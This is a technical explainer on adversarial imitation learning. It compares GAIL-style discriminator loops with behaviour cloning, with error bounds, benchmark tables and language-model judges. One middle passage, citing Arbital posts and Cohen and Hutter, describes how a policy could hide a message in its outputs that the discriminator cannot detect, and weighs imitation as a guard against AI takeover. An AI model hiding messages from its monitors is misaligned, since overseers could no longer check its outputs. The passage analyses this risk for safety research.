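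The discriminator could have used a much easier cue, the commanded speed. The expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second, whereas the trained policy commanded exactly 1.0 on 99.65 per cent of steps. Attributing every command above 0.2 to the policy would classify about 99.8 per cent of a balanced sample correctly. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated the sources by speed alone, so they do not claim that the narrow range of logits caused the poor play. Their suggestion is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 55 to 60 per cent, unless the extreme commands appeared only late in training. They also stopped updating the discriminator whenever it correctly classified more than 75 per cent of the policy's samples, which may have kept it from learning the speed difference properly. Varying the speed in the same way as the distance would help to settle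 the question.

### What an accuracy near 50 per cent means

With equal numbers of samples from each source, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + 1/4 · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p and q are again the frequencies of a sample under the expert and the policy. For the two-action example in the first round, this is 65 per cent. The formula gives an upper limit on accuracy, so a high accuracy on new data proves that the sources differ. A low accuracy proves nothing by itself, because the discriminator may be too weak or lack the necessary inputs. In Klask, 55 to 60 per cent was compatible with commands five times as fast as the expert's.

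Training a fresh classifier can often decide between these explanations. The classifier trains on a frozen policy, without the restrictions that kept the original discriminator in balance with the policy. It should also receive information that the original lacked, such as several successive frames. If its accuracy on held-out samples is much higher than the original's, the original was too weak. If its accuracy also stays near 50 per cent, the policy is probably close to the expert in every respect that this kind of classifier can detect.

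If the discriminator's accuracy is high, held-out demonstrations can show whether it has memorised the training demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations for the task with additional blocks. GAIL's discriminator gave scores near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on and below 0.5 to the new ones, misclassifying them as the policy's. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups alike.

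The next step is to find out which difference the classifier uses. Changing one input at a time, as in the Klask experiment, works when the inputs have clear meanings. With images, it is easier to remove a suspected cue and see what changes. Żołna and colleagues started training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the positions no longer distinguished the expert from the policy, and GAIL did much better. Training a classifier on only the first frames, or only the actions, can also show whether they contain a cue.

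None of this replaces measuring performance on the task. TRAIL's policies sometimes did better than the human demonstrators, so an ideal classifier could have told them apart, and there was no reason to want them harder to distinguish. A good task score doesn't prove that the discriminator was useful either. Żołna and colleagues also trained a policy with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame of its own, which gave it no information about which of its actions were better. The policy still earned about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, probably because its replay buffer included the demonstrations and its critic learned to value states like them. It scored less than 5 when the extra blocks were present.

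### When the expert and the policy have different abilities

A policy that fools a perfect discriminator does the task as well as the expert, but often the learner can't learn such a policy. In *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the person sometimes does.

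This robot can imitate the person most convincingly by failing every time. If it does, the optimal D for a failure is 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or 0.048. For a slow success it is 0, because the person never stacks slowly. The reward is therefore higher for failure, even though anyone using the robot would prefer the slow success. A stronger discriminator would not help, because this one is already optimal. Its accuracy falls only from 100 to 97.5 per cent when the robot switches from always succeeding to always failing, so the high accuracy would at least show that the imitation is poor.

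A discriminator that saw only the finished pile would reward slow success, but the designer would have to know that speed is irrelevant. TRAIL's constraining sets supply the same kind of knowledge, though assuming that speed is irrelevant would be wrong for a driver who has to brake. Christiano's own answer is to return to maximising either a reward inferred from the demonstrations or a rater's score. Inferring a reward is difficult here because demonstrations with no slow successes contain no direct evidence that a slow success is better than a quick failure.

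He proposes another solution in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human still has to complete the task, but tries to do so in a way that the discriminator classifies as the machine's. The person in the example would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a success. The human must understand which differences the discriminator uses to tell them apart. The result is also limited to what the human and the machine can do in a similar way. If one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they have no shared way to move, although each can move in its own way. The proposal is a theoretical sketch without experiments.

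When the policy is more capable than the discriminator, the danger is instead that the discriminator may miss important differences. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* points out that a discriminator can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve one, so it can catch a policy that fails at puzzles humans always solve. But if the policy produces pictures with a message hidden in the pixels, the discriminator may never find it, because changing an output in one important way is easier than checking for every possible change. The adversarial reward doesn't encourage the policy to hide a message, but it also doesn't penalize a message that the discriminator can't detect.

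Letting the discriminator inspect the policy's internal workings would not solve this, because those workings would immediately reveal which source it was looking at, as a comment on *a possible training procedure for human imitators* points out. The post suggests dropping the adversary and training the model to predict human output piece by piece, scoring it on the probability it gave to what the human actually wrote. Hidden changes then lower the score even if no one can detect them. The drawback is that predicting a human's output may be computationally harder than producing something that passes for it.

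Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more optimistic about imitation as a goal. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to recognise as one. Their argument concerns advanced systems that learn to imitate by supervised learning, and it covers extinction, a far larger departure from human behaviour than a hidden message. It applies only partly to the adversarial loop, because the discriminator can penalise a difference, however obvious, only if it appears in the samples collected during training. A policy that passes in training may still behave differently in situations that neither the expert nor the policy has encountered.

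## How the loop differs from behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning and the adversarial loop start from the same recordings, but only the loop runs the policy during training. They also differ in what they optimise and what they produce:

| | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial loop |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data | states and actions | states and actions, or states alone with GAIfO |
| Environment | not needed for training | usually millions of steps |
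| Objective | likelihood of the expert's actions in the expert's states | match between the states and actions that policy and expert visit |
| Result | a policy | a policy and, with AIRL's discriminator, a reward |

Adversarial training usually needs a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon gave GAIL 1.5 million steps to learn to balance a pole on a cart, 25 million for most of their simulated robots and 75 million for the humanoid, while cloning used none. Cloning methods are usually *offline*, meaning they learn from fixed data alone. Adversarial methods rarely are, and all but one of those that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list in their survey interact with the environment.

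*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it counter-intuitive to turn the fairly easy problem of copying an expert into a series of hard reinforcement learning problems. The loop partly addresses this objection by taking one small policy step per round, but the policy still has to explore.

Unlike a cloned policy, a learned reward can be used for planning. The lecture notes *An Invitation to Imitation* point out that a policy which only reacts to its current input is often short-sighted. A planner looks ahead, but it needs a cost function, which engineers usually design by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply that function. GAIL lacks this benefit because its discriminator is of little use after training.

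### Covering modes and dropping them

An expert may solve the same task in several ways, called *modes*. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* gives the example of a maze in which the demonstrators first go left 40 per cent of the time and right 60 per cent. We can represent left as a steering angle near −1 and right as one near +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. There is a wall straight ahead, at 0. The policy draws its steering angle from a single bell curve, a common choice for robots.

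Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the expert's actions. Apart from a constant, this loss is the forward KL divergence from the expert's action distribution to the policy's, which heavily penalises a policy for assigning very low probability to actions the expert takes.

The adversarial objective also averages over the policy's own samples, so it penalises actions that the expert would not take. For two candidate policies, the divergences are:

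| Policy | Forward KL (cloning) | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | Reverse KL (logit reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad curve, mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 18 |
| Narrow curve at +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 79 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The broad curve is the best single bell curve for cloning. It covers both modes, but about half its actions lie between −0.7 and 0.7, where the expert almost never steers. The two adversarial divergences are lower for the narrow curve, which gives a policy that never goes left or hits the wall.

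The conflict arises because one bell curve cannot represent two modes. A policy flexible enough to copy the expert's distribution would bring all three divergences to zero. Even with such a policy, the adversarial loop may drop a mode, because it learns only from actions the policy tries. Suppose the policy goes left once in 1,000 attempts. The optimal logit reward for going left is log(0.4/0.001), or 5.99, compared with −0.51 for going right. But a batch of 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no left turns, so the policy rarely receives the large reward that would correct it. Cloning trains on the expert's recorded left turns however rarely the policy goes left.

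Dropping a mode does no harm if the aim is to get through the maze, but it is a problem if the policy has to reproduce a population, such as the range of drivers in a traffic simulator.

### How small errors add up

Cloning has a second weakness that a more flexible policy doesn't remove. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that supervised learning assumes the same distribution of inputs in training and use, whereas a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. They show that errors therefore compound, giving a regret bound (a limit on the loss relative to the expert) that grows with the square of the number of steps.

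Suppose a cloned driver makes an error with probability ε = 0.001 at each step, as long as it stays in states like the expert's. After the first error it is off course, the demonstrations offer no guidance, and in the worst case it never recovers. Step t is then lost if an error has occurred at or before it, so the expected number of lost steps out of H is

Σ (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ), summed over t = 1 to H.

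If the driver corrects every error at once, the expected loss is only εH.

| Steps per drive | Lost without recovery | Lost with immediate correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 |

Doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the first figure and only doubles the second.

Let ε be the policy's average error rate in states that the expert visits, and let each step of an H-step drive cost between 0 and 1. The chance of at least one error during the drive is at most Hε, and an error adds at most H to the drive's cost. This gives a general bound of H²ε on the expected added cost. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001 the bound is 10, about twice the exact figure, because it counts every error as if it came at the start.

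A linear bound needs two further conditions. First, an error must add at most a fixed amount u to the loss, because a competent driver could recover from it. Second, the error rate ε must be low in states that the policy itself reaches, so that this policy does recover. The loss is then at most uHε. The first condition alone doesn't help cloning, since a driver who has never seen the car drift towards the kerb may not know how to steer back.

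Ross and Bagnell meet the second condition by training over several episodes of interaction, gradually passing control from the expert to the learned policy. They tested two such algorithms on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on a Mario game with a near-optimal planner as the expert. DAgger, a later method, asks the expert for the right action in the states that the learner reaches. These methods need the expert to remain available. GAIL works from fixed recordings, but Ho and Ermon note that it must explore randomly to learn which actions bring it closer to the expert.

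Bergerault and colleagues' bound for occupancy matching grows only linearly with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). It isn't directly comparable with cloning's H²ε, because ε measures action errors, while the error in occupancy matching measures the mismatch in visited states, which already includes the compounding. In the 100-step example, a policy with an action error of 0.1 per cent spends 4.9 per cent of its steps off course. The loop's advantage is that it trains directly on this mismatch, which cloning's loss doesn't include, though it may not succeed in making the mismatch small.

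### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

The H²ε bound takes the error rate per step as given. Counting errors per drive instead leads to a more favourable result for cloning.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the designer has N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Call a candidate bad if it would depart from the expert at some point on more than a fraction q of the expert's drives. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with all n recorded drives is less than (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). The chance that *any* bad candidate does so is at most N · exp(−qn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

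q = log(N/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate policy that fits the recordings departs from the expert on at most a fraction q = log(N/δ)/n of drives. Each such drive loses at most H steps, so the expected loss is at most H · q steps per drive. With a million candidates (N), 1,000 demonstrations (n) and δ = 0.05, q is 1.7 per cent. The expected loss is then at most 1.7 steps out of 100, or 3.4 out of 200, even if the policy never recovers from an error.

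The usual log loss extends this argument to policies that choose actions at random. Summing −log π(a|s) along a drive gives the negative log-probability of the whole drive, apart from the transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. Maximising the likelihood of individual actions therefore also maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories. If the expert also chooses actions at random, the general bound is weaker and shrinks only as 1/√n.

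The argument relies on the policy using one rule throughout the drive, so that N doesn't grow with H. If the expert could instead follow a different rule at each of the 100 steps, chosen from a million, there would be a million to the power of 100 combinations. Then log(N/δ)/n would be 1.38, and a bound of 138 per cent of drives guarantees nothing. For longer drives, log N would grow in proportion to H, which brings back the quadratic growth.

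*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Even if the expert is deterministic, a learner that cannot interact with the environment may lose an amount proportional to SH²/n, with S states, H steps and n demonstrations, because some states never appear in the demonstrations. Suppose each of 100 steps has its own rare state, which occurs with probability 0.001. A thousand demonstrations will miss about 37 of these states. If the policy chooses wrongly in each of those and cannot recover, it loses about 1.8 steps per drive. With 200 steps it loses about 7.2, because the demonstrations miss twice as many states and each mistake loses twice as many steps.

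### What interaction adds

Knowledge of the environment can fill some of the gaps in the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations never show the car 40 metres behind the one in front, but a gust of wind puts it there with 20 steps left. Speeding up slightly brings it back to the expert's 30 metres, while easing off leaves it permanently farther behind. Cloning has no example to copy, so its choice depends on how the network happens to generalise.

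With the adversarial loop, the policy can learn to speed up. At 40 metres the discriminator's output, D, is close to 0 for both actions, so neither earns an immediate reward under GAIL's formula. But speeding up leads back to states where D is about 1/2, which earn 0.69 on each of the remaining 19 steps, or about 13 in total, while easing off earns nothing. The expert never demonstrated this correction, but the policy learns it because it leads back to demonstrated states. If the action doesn't affect the next state, both choices lead to the same future and the benefit disappears.

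The theory supports this advantage, though not as strongly as the example suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also shows that when the expert is deterministic, a learner who knows the transition probabilities can reduce the loss to the order of S · H^1.5/n, an improvement by a factor of √H, or 10 for 100 steps. This result assumes exact knowledge and an ideal algorithm, whereas GAIL has to learn about the environment by trial.

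A different argument suggests that the loop should have no advantage over cloning. Suppose that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward can be any function of state and action. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Every policy π is optimal for the reward r = log π, so searching over all rewards is the same as searching over all policies for the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Cloning already does this, and the policy's own samples contain no information about the expert that could improve the fit.

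Despite this equivalence, the loop can have an advantage over behaviour cloning in two ways. First, the likelihood doesn't depend on what a policy does in states missing from the demonstrations, so policies that differ only there fit equally well. The form of the reward and the dynamics then determine which one the loop learns, as they do at 40 metres. Second, the designer can restrict the reward, for instance to a function of the state alone, which usually has fewer free values than a policy. If such a reward explains the expert's behaviour, fewer demonstrations may be enough to find it. For example, "keep 30 metres away" is a short rule, but the pedal movements that achieve it depend on speed, slope and load. A wrong restriction does harm, as it did for the state-only version of AIRL on Half-Cheetah.

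The bounds look contradictory until their assumptions stand next to them:

| Setting | Expected loss, up to constants | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε in the expert's states | H²ε | none about recovery |
| Error rate ε in the policy's own states | uHε | an error costs at most u |
| Cloning with one rule for all steps | H · log(N/δ)/n | deterministic expert among N candidates |
| Worst case without interaction | SH²/n | the rule may change at every step |
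| Known transition probabilities | at most S · H^1.5/n | deterministic expert |

These results are compatible, and the disagreement is over which assumptions describe real tasks. A neural network normally applies one rule at every step, which fits the assumption in the third row, but it can also represent so many policies that the guarantee from a handful of demonstrations may still be very weak. Cloning's loss does not have to grow quadratically, and interaction can sometimes help.

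### GAIL's control tasks

Ho and Ermon's benchmark compares the two methods at several dataset sizes on nine tasks. Each demonstration contributes about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives the average scores with the fewest and the most demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, fewest | GAIL, most | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 and 10 | 72 | 177 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
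| Acrobot | 1 and 10 | −131 | −95 | −77 | −79 | −75 |
| Mountain Car | 1 and 10 | −137 | −123 | −102 | −101 | −99 |
| Reacher | 4 and 18 | −11.0 | −4.8 | −67.2 | −8.3 | −4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 and 25 | −494 | 3,719 | 4,516 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 and 25 | 51 | 3,384 | 3,614 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 and 25 | 32 | 1,599 | 4,878 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 and 25 | 1,612 | 3,236 | 3,187 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
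| Humanoid | 80 and 240 | 1,397 | 5,661 | 10,201 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL outperformed behaviour cloning on every task except Reacher, often by a wide margin when there were few demonstrations. Cloning came close on Hopper with 25 demonstrations, but remained far behind on the humanoid even with 240.

On Reacher, cloning beat GAIL with 4 and 18 demonstrations and was about level with it at 11 (−6.2 for cloning, −6.1 for GAIL). An entropy bonus narrowed the gap at 18, but cloning stayed ahead. One likely reason cloning did well is that the arm can't fall over, so a small error doesn't ruin the rest of the episode.

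The benchmark is less favourable to cloning than it first appears. Cloning trained on 70 per cent of the pairs and used the rest to decide when to stop training. On tasks with 1,000-step episodes, keeping only every twentieth step leaves 50 pairs per episode, which gives cloning much less to copy. Part of GAIL's lead on Hopper may come from survival bias, since Kostrikov and colleagues beat cloning there with a constant reward.

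The scores for the large robots are also less certain than their precision suggests. Except on Reacher and the three classic tasks, each average comes from 50 runs of a single trained policy. Cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18. Chance differences between training runs or sampled demonstrations are a more likely cause of this drop than the extra data. GAIL's advantage with four demonstrations on HalfCheetah and Hopper is far too large to be explained by chance, but chance could affect the exact number of demonstrations that cloning appears to need.

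### Cloning with diffusion and flow-matching policies

Newer cloning methods replace the bell curve over actions with a generative model. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. A *flow-matching policy* learns a velocity field that carries noise to an action. Either can go left around a wall on one run and right on the next, without steering into the wall. They still train only on the expert's states, so their errors can still compound.

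*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* compares both with adversarial methods on six simulated tasks, each with four random seeds. DRAIL is a version of GAIL with a diffusion-based discriminator, and FA-OPD is the paper's own hybrid. The first four rows give success rates and the last two give returns:

| Task | Diffusion cloning | Flow cloning | GAIL | VAIL | DRAIL | FA-OPD |
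|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walks to a goal | 82% | 83% | 65% | 77% | 71% | 82% |
| Maze | 56% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| Hand rotates a block | 91% | 90% | 93% | 57% | 78% | 98% |
| Arm picks up a block | 83% | 55% | 28% | 85% | 71% | 99.8% |
| Hopper | 1,433 | 1,950 | 2,922 | 2,878 | 3,183 | 3,359 |
| Walker2d | 2,204 | 2,385 | 1,698 | 1,157 | 3,123 | 4,164 |

GAIL, VAIL and DRAIL each beat diffusion cloning on three of the six tasks and lost on the other three, a much more even result than in 2016. Flow cloning came first on the ant task, where the demonstrations fully cover a simple path to the goal and exploration adds little. AIRL did well in the maze, with 82 per cent, but never picked up the block and scored −5 on Walker2d. A score that low suggests that training failed altogether, so it is little evidence of how AIRL compares with cloning when it works.

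A further test in the maze varied how much of the task the demonstrations covered:

| Coverage | Diffusion cloning | GAIL | AIRL | DRAIL | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53% | 65% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| 50% | 74% | 66% | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| 75% | 84% | 81% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100% | 89% | 86% | 87% | 86% | 97% |

When the demonstrations covered a quarter of the situations, diffusion cloning did worse than GAIL, AIRL and DRAIL but better than WAIL, a variant of GAIL based on the Wasserstein distance, which reached only 32 per cent. With full coverage, it slightly outperformed GAIL, AIRL and DRAIL as well. One would expect this if interaction mainly helps in states that the demonstrations leave out.

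The Walker2d results do not fit this pattern. Diffusion cloning beat GAIL at every dataset size from 1,000 to 2,500 state-action pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it scored 1,573 and GAIL scored 903. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had reached 4,878 with about 200 pairs on an earlier version of the task. Among other differences, the two studies used different experts and different reinforcement-learning algorithms, either of which could account for much of the gap. Whether adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations than cloning evidently depends on how well the adversarial training works.

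Interacting with the environment didn't guarantee robustness. When the hand's starting positions and goals varied more than in the demonstrations, the success rate of the two cloning methods fell from about 91 per cent to nearly 82. GAIL's fell from a similar level to about 50 per cent with only slightly more variation.

### Combining the two

The simplest hybrid starts the loop from a cloned policy. Ho and Ermon expected this to speed up GAIL considerably, since cloning needs no interaction with the environment. Orsini and colleagues found only a slight benefit, because the discriminator and critic start untrained. A natural precaution would be to train both on the cloned policy's samples before updating the policy. Even then, a cloned start helps only where cloning already produces reasonable behaviour.

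*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* uses the demonstrations to reduce the exploration a learner needs. It builds on earlier results about learners that know which states a strong policy visits. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two exits each. Random choices reach the goal once in 1,024 attempts on average. A learner that starts at the last junction on the expert's route succeeds half the time. It can then move its starting point back one junction at a time, needing about 20 attempts in all. This requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state.

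A third kind of hybrid keeps a cloning term inside the loop. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FM-IRL*, train a flow-matching model, the teacher, on both expert and policy data, with a label that tells it which source to imitate. The teacher serves as the discriminator. For a given state-action pair, let d₁ be its prediction error under the expert label and d₀ its error under the policy label. FA-OPD, the 2026 successor, adds a scale factor τ, so that

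D = exp(−d₁/τ) / (exp(−d₁/τ) + exp(−d₀/τ)),

and the logit reward is (d₀ − d₁)/τ. With τ = 0.1, errors of 0.3 and 0.4 give a reward of 1 and a D of 0.73. The paper on FA-OPD says that this τ keeps D away from 0 and 1, but a value below 1 does the opposite: with τ = 1, D would be 0.52. The reward itself doesn't flatten, because it depends only on the difference between the errors.

The teacher also generates actions for the policy to copy. The policy, a small network called the student, maximises

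(expected return under the learned reward) − β · (average of |a − a_T|²),

where a is the student's action, a_T is the teacher's and β sets the weight of copying. In FM-IRL the teacher generates both the state and the action, so the copying term covers only expert-like states, as ordinary cloning does. FA-OPD asks the teacher for an action in states that the student has actually visited. This resembles DAgger, with the difference that DAgger consults a real expert. A teacher trained on demonstrations has to extrapolate when the student strays, and the discriminator, which is the same network, has to extrapolate in the same places.

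The two terms can also conflict. In the maze where the teacher turns left 40 per cent of the time and right 60 per cent, the action that minimises the squared distance to the teacher's choices is 0.2, which steers the student almost straight at the wall. The adversarial reward has to outweigh the squared-distance term for the student to choose one side.

Experiments on the block-picking task support a moderate weight, β, on the copying term. The student learned faster and better with β at 0.5, 1 or 2 than with no copying term, and 2 worked best. Raising β to 5 slowed learning, although the student reached a similar level by 7 million steps. With β at 10, it remained clearly behind. The larger values had only two runs each.

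Using the flow-matching model as the policy would make the student unnecessary, but such policies are hard to train by reinforcement learning because each action takes many computation steps. In the maze, the student reached a success rate of 88 per cent. Four ways of training a flow-matching policy with the same learned reward, including one that used the copying term, reached between 5 and 16 per cent.

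The quality of the demonstrations sets another limit. On Walker2d, the researchers trained the hybrid and the two cloning methods on experts of different skill:

| Expert's return | Diffusion cloning | Flow cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 2,091 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

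With the weakest expert, cloning reproduced the poor behaviour, and the hybrid did worse. With better experts, the hybrid far outperformed cloning. Both papers claim that it surpassed the expert in the second and third rows, but it scored higher only in the second, by 128, which is less than the standard deviation of 312 across seeds.

Wan and colleagues report figures for FM-IRL identical to those the later paper reports for FA-OPD, although the two methods apply the copying term in different states. All seven FM-IRL authors also worked on FA-OPD. The two sets of results therefore count as one piece of evidence for this kind of hybrid, and we can't tell from this test whether correcting the student in its own states works better than correcting it in the expert's.

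## The loop in language-model training

A language model can serve as the policy in the loop without any change to its design, because it already assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning has recently improved language models' reasoning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and supply a verifiable reward. No such program exists for a poem or a research proposal, but good examples of both are easy to find, so several research groups have used the adversarial loop to learn a reward from examples.

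### Tokens as actions

The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory ends when the model stops generating text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning in this setting. It raises the probability of each token in a demonstration, given the tokens before it. The discriminator is usually a language model too, and researchers call it a *judge* or *critic*.

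The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, so trying an action requires no robot or simulator, just the computation to generate more text. The dynamics are known exactly, and a trainer can return to any earlier state by deleting what followed. Training still needs policy gradients because the model samples each token.

AIRL's guarantee of a reusable reward does not carry over to language models. The state is the text so far, which contains every token the model has chosen, so a reward restricted to states can still depend on the actions. Text also fails the decomposability condition, which requires a chain of links between any two states. Two states are linked if both can directly follow the same state. For texts, this means they can differ only in their last token, so linked texts have the same length and no chain connects a short text to a longer one.

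Deterministic outcomes also bring back the argument that the loop cannot beat cloning if the reward can be any function of state and action. For language models, the main opening for an advantage is hidden reasoning. Many models write a long reasoning trace z before giving an answer a to a question q, while most demonstrations contain only the answer. The probability of the answer is then

π(a|q) = Σ π(z, a|q), summed over all possible traces z.

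*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that there are far too many traces to compute this sum, so SFT cannot maximise it directly. Reinforcement learning can avoid computing the sum by sampling one trace and its answer, scoring the answer, and adjusting the probability of the whole text. The model can then learn reasoning that nobody demonstrated.

Most of these methods also penalise the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before training. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

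π(a|q) = π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q).

This is the maximum-entropy model with the reference model as its starting point. Cai and colleagues show that the reward's gradient keeps its earlier form, apart from a factor of 1/β. The learned reward now depends on the reference model as well as the expert, so the same demonstrations can produce different rewards for different starting models. In the two-action example with β = 1, matching the expert's 0.8 probability of action a requires a reward gap of 1.39 if the reference model chooses that action half the time, but only 0.54 if it chooses it 70 per cent of the time.

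### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

TextGAIL had applied GAIL's approach to text by 2021, using smaller language models and also training the policy directly on the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues apply the loop to models that reason. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses the demonstrations only to train the judge. Each round has five parts:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight on most tasks, with a reasoning trace before each one.
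2. A parser separates the answer from the reasoning. Badly formatted outputs receive a reward of 0 and stay out of the judge's training data.
3. The judge receives the prompt and one answer. It produces a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and its probability for A is D.
4. The policy learns from D as its only reward, apart from the KL penalty. The update uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt.
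5. The judge trains on the new answers and the reference answers with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The judge never receives the policy's reasoning. The reference answers come without reasoning, so a judge that received the traces could identify the policy's answers by whether a trace was present. Badly formatted outputs also stay out of the judge's training data, because reasoning could leak into the part that should contain only the answer.

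A gate keeps the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. After a warm-up period, the judge skips its update whenever a moving average of its accuracy exceeds a threshold, which was 90 per cent for multiplication and 75 per cent for the other tasks. It updates anyway after 20 skips in a row for multiplication, or 50 for the other tasks.

The hardest experiment, writing grant abstracts, used two more measures against instability. One was a replay buffer, which added 512 generated answers from the last 500 batches to each judge update. The other was averaging, which used two copies of the judge. The first copy trained on the classification task, while the second computed the rewards and moved 0.5 per cent of the way towards the first after each update. At that rate, the second copy takes about 138 updates to cover half of a lasting change in the first. Averaging smooths the reward but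 also makes it lag behind changes in the judge, which can make the policy overshoot.

### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks where a program can check the answers, but used the program only to evaluate it. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters respectively:

- Multiplying two four-digit numbers.
- Countdown-Code, which asks for a small program containing an arithmetic expression. The expression must use each given number once and reach a target.
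- Converting SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. For example, CCO is ethanol, with the formula C2H6O.

The table gives accuracy for multiplication and SMILES, and average reward for Countdown-Code, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval:

| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
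| Verifiable reward × judge | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
| SFT | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.878 ± 0.023 | 0.816 ± 0.027 |

With a larger judge, RAL matched training on the verifiable reward on multiplication and Countdown-Code, where the intervals overlap, and clearly beat it on SMILES. Countdown-Code gives a reward of 0.2 to a program that has the right format but fails the test. If every program had the right format, RAL's score of 0.878 would mean it solved 85 per cent of the problems, and SFT's score of 0.449 would mean it solved 31 per cent.

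SFT scored only 0.5 per cent on multiplication, but cloning and RAL were solving different problems. The SFT model was trained on bare answers and had to answer without reasoning, while RAL's policy could work through the multiplication before giving the eight-digit product. On SMILES, where the answer mostly requires counting atoms, SFT did better than every other method. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less on this task.

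They explain RAL's lead over the verifiable reward on SMILES by noting that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If the policy gets a formula right 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal for them. The judge can still score one wrong formula above another, and many more groups did produce a signal in RAL.

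The comparison favours RAL in two ways. RAL trained for longer than the methods with a verifiable reward, on the grounds that it has to learn its reward first. Each run's reported score is also its best result on the evaluation problems, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high score.

RAL also had some help in learning what a correct answer is. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code states the rules for a valid solution, and its prompt for multiplication describes the reference as the exact product. GPT-5.5 wrote the reference solutions for Countdown-Code, and a program removed the incorrect ones. The program did not check the policy's own answers during training. Still, someone using the method on grant proposals would have no exact rules to put in the prompt and no program to filter the references.

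### The size of the judge

On multiplication, a policy trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge reached about 86 per cent. Judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters nearly matched the verifiable reward after 2,000 steps and fully matched it by 3,000. Judge size mattered more on Countdown-Code, where policies trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse. A 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifiable reward on that task, and a 32-billion-parameter judge, almost 19 times the size of the policy, overtook it by step 4,000. The judge adds compute to training but isn't needed to run the finished policy.

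A judge that answers with one token has no room to carry out a long multiplication, but it can still detect errors. The product of 4,321 and 1,234 must end in 4 and be a little over 5 million, so an answer of 6,332,117 is wrong on both counts. Once the policy gets the size and the last digit right, the judge has to rely on the digits in between to tell the policy's answers from the references. Bou and colleagues propose that the loop creates this kind of curriculum, in which the judge moves from superficial differences to deeper ones.

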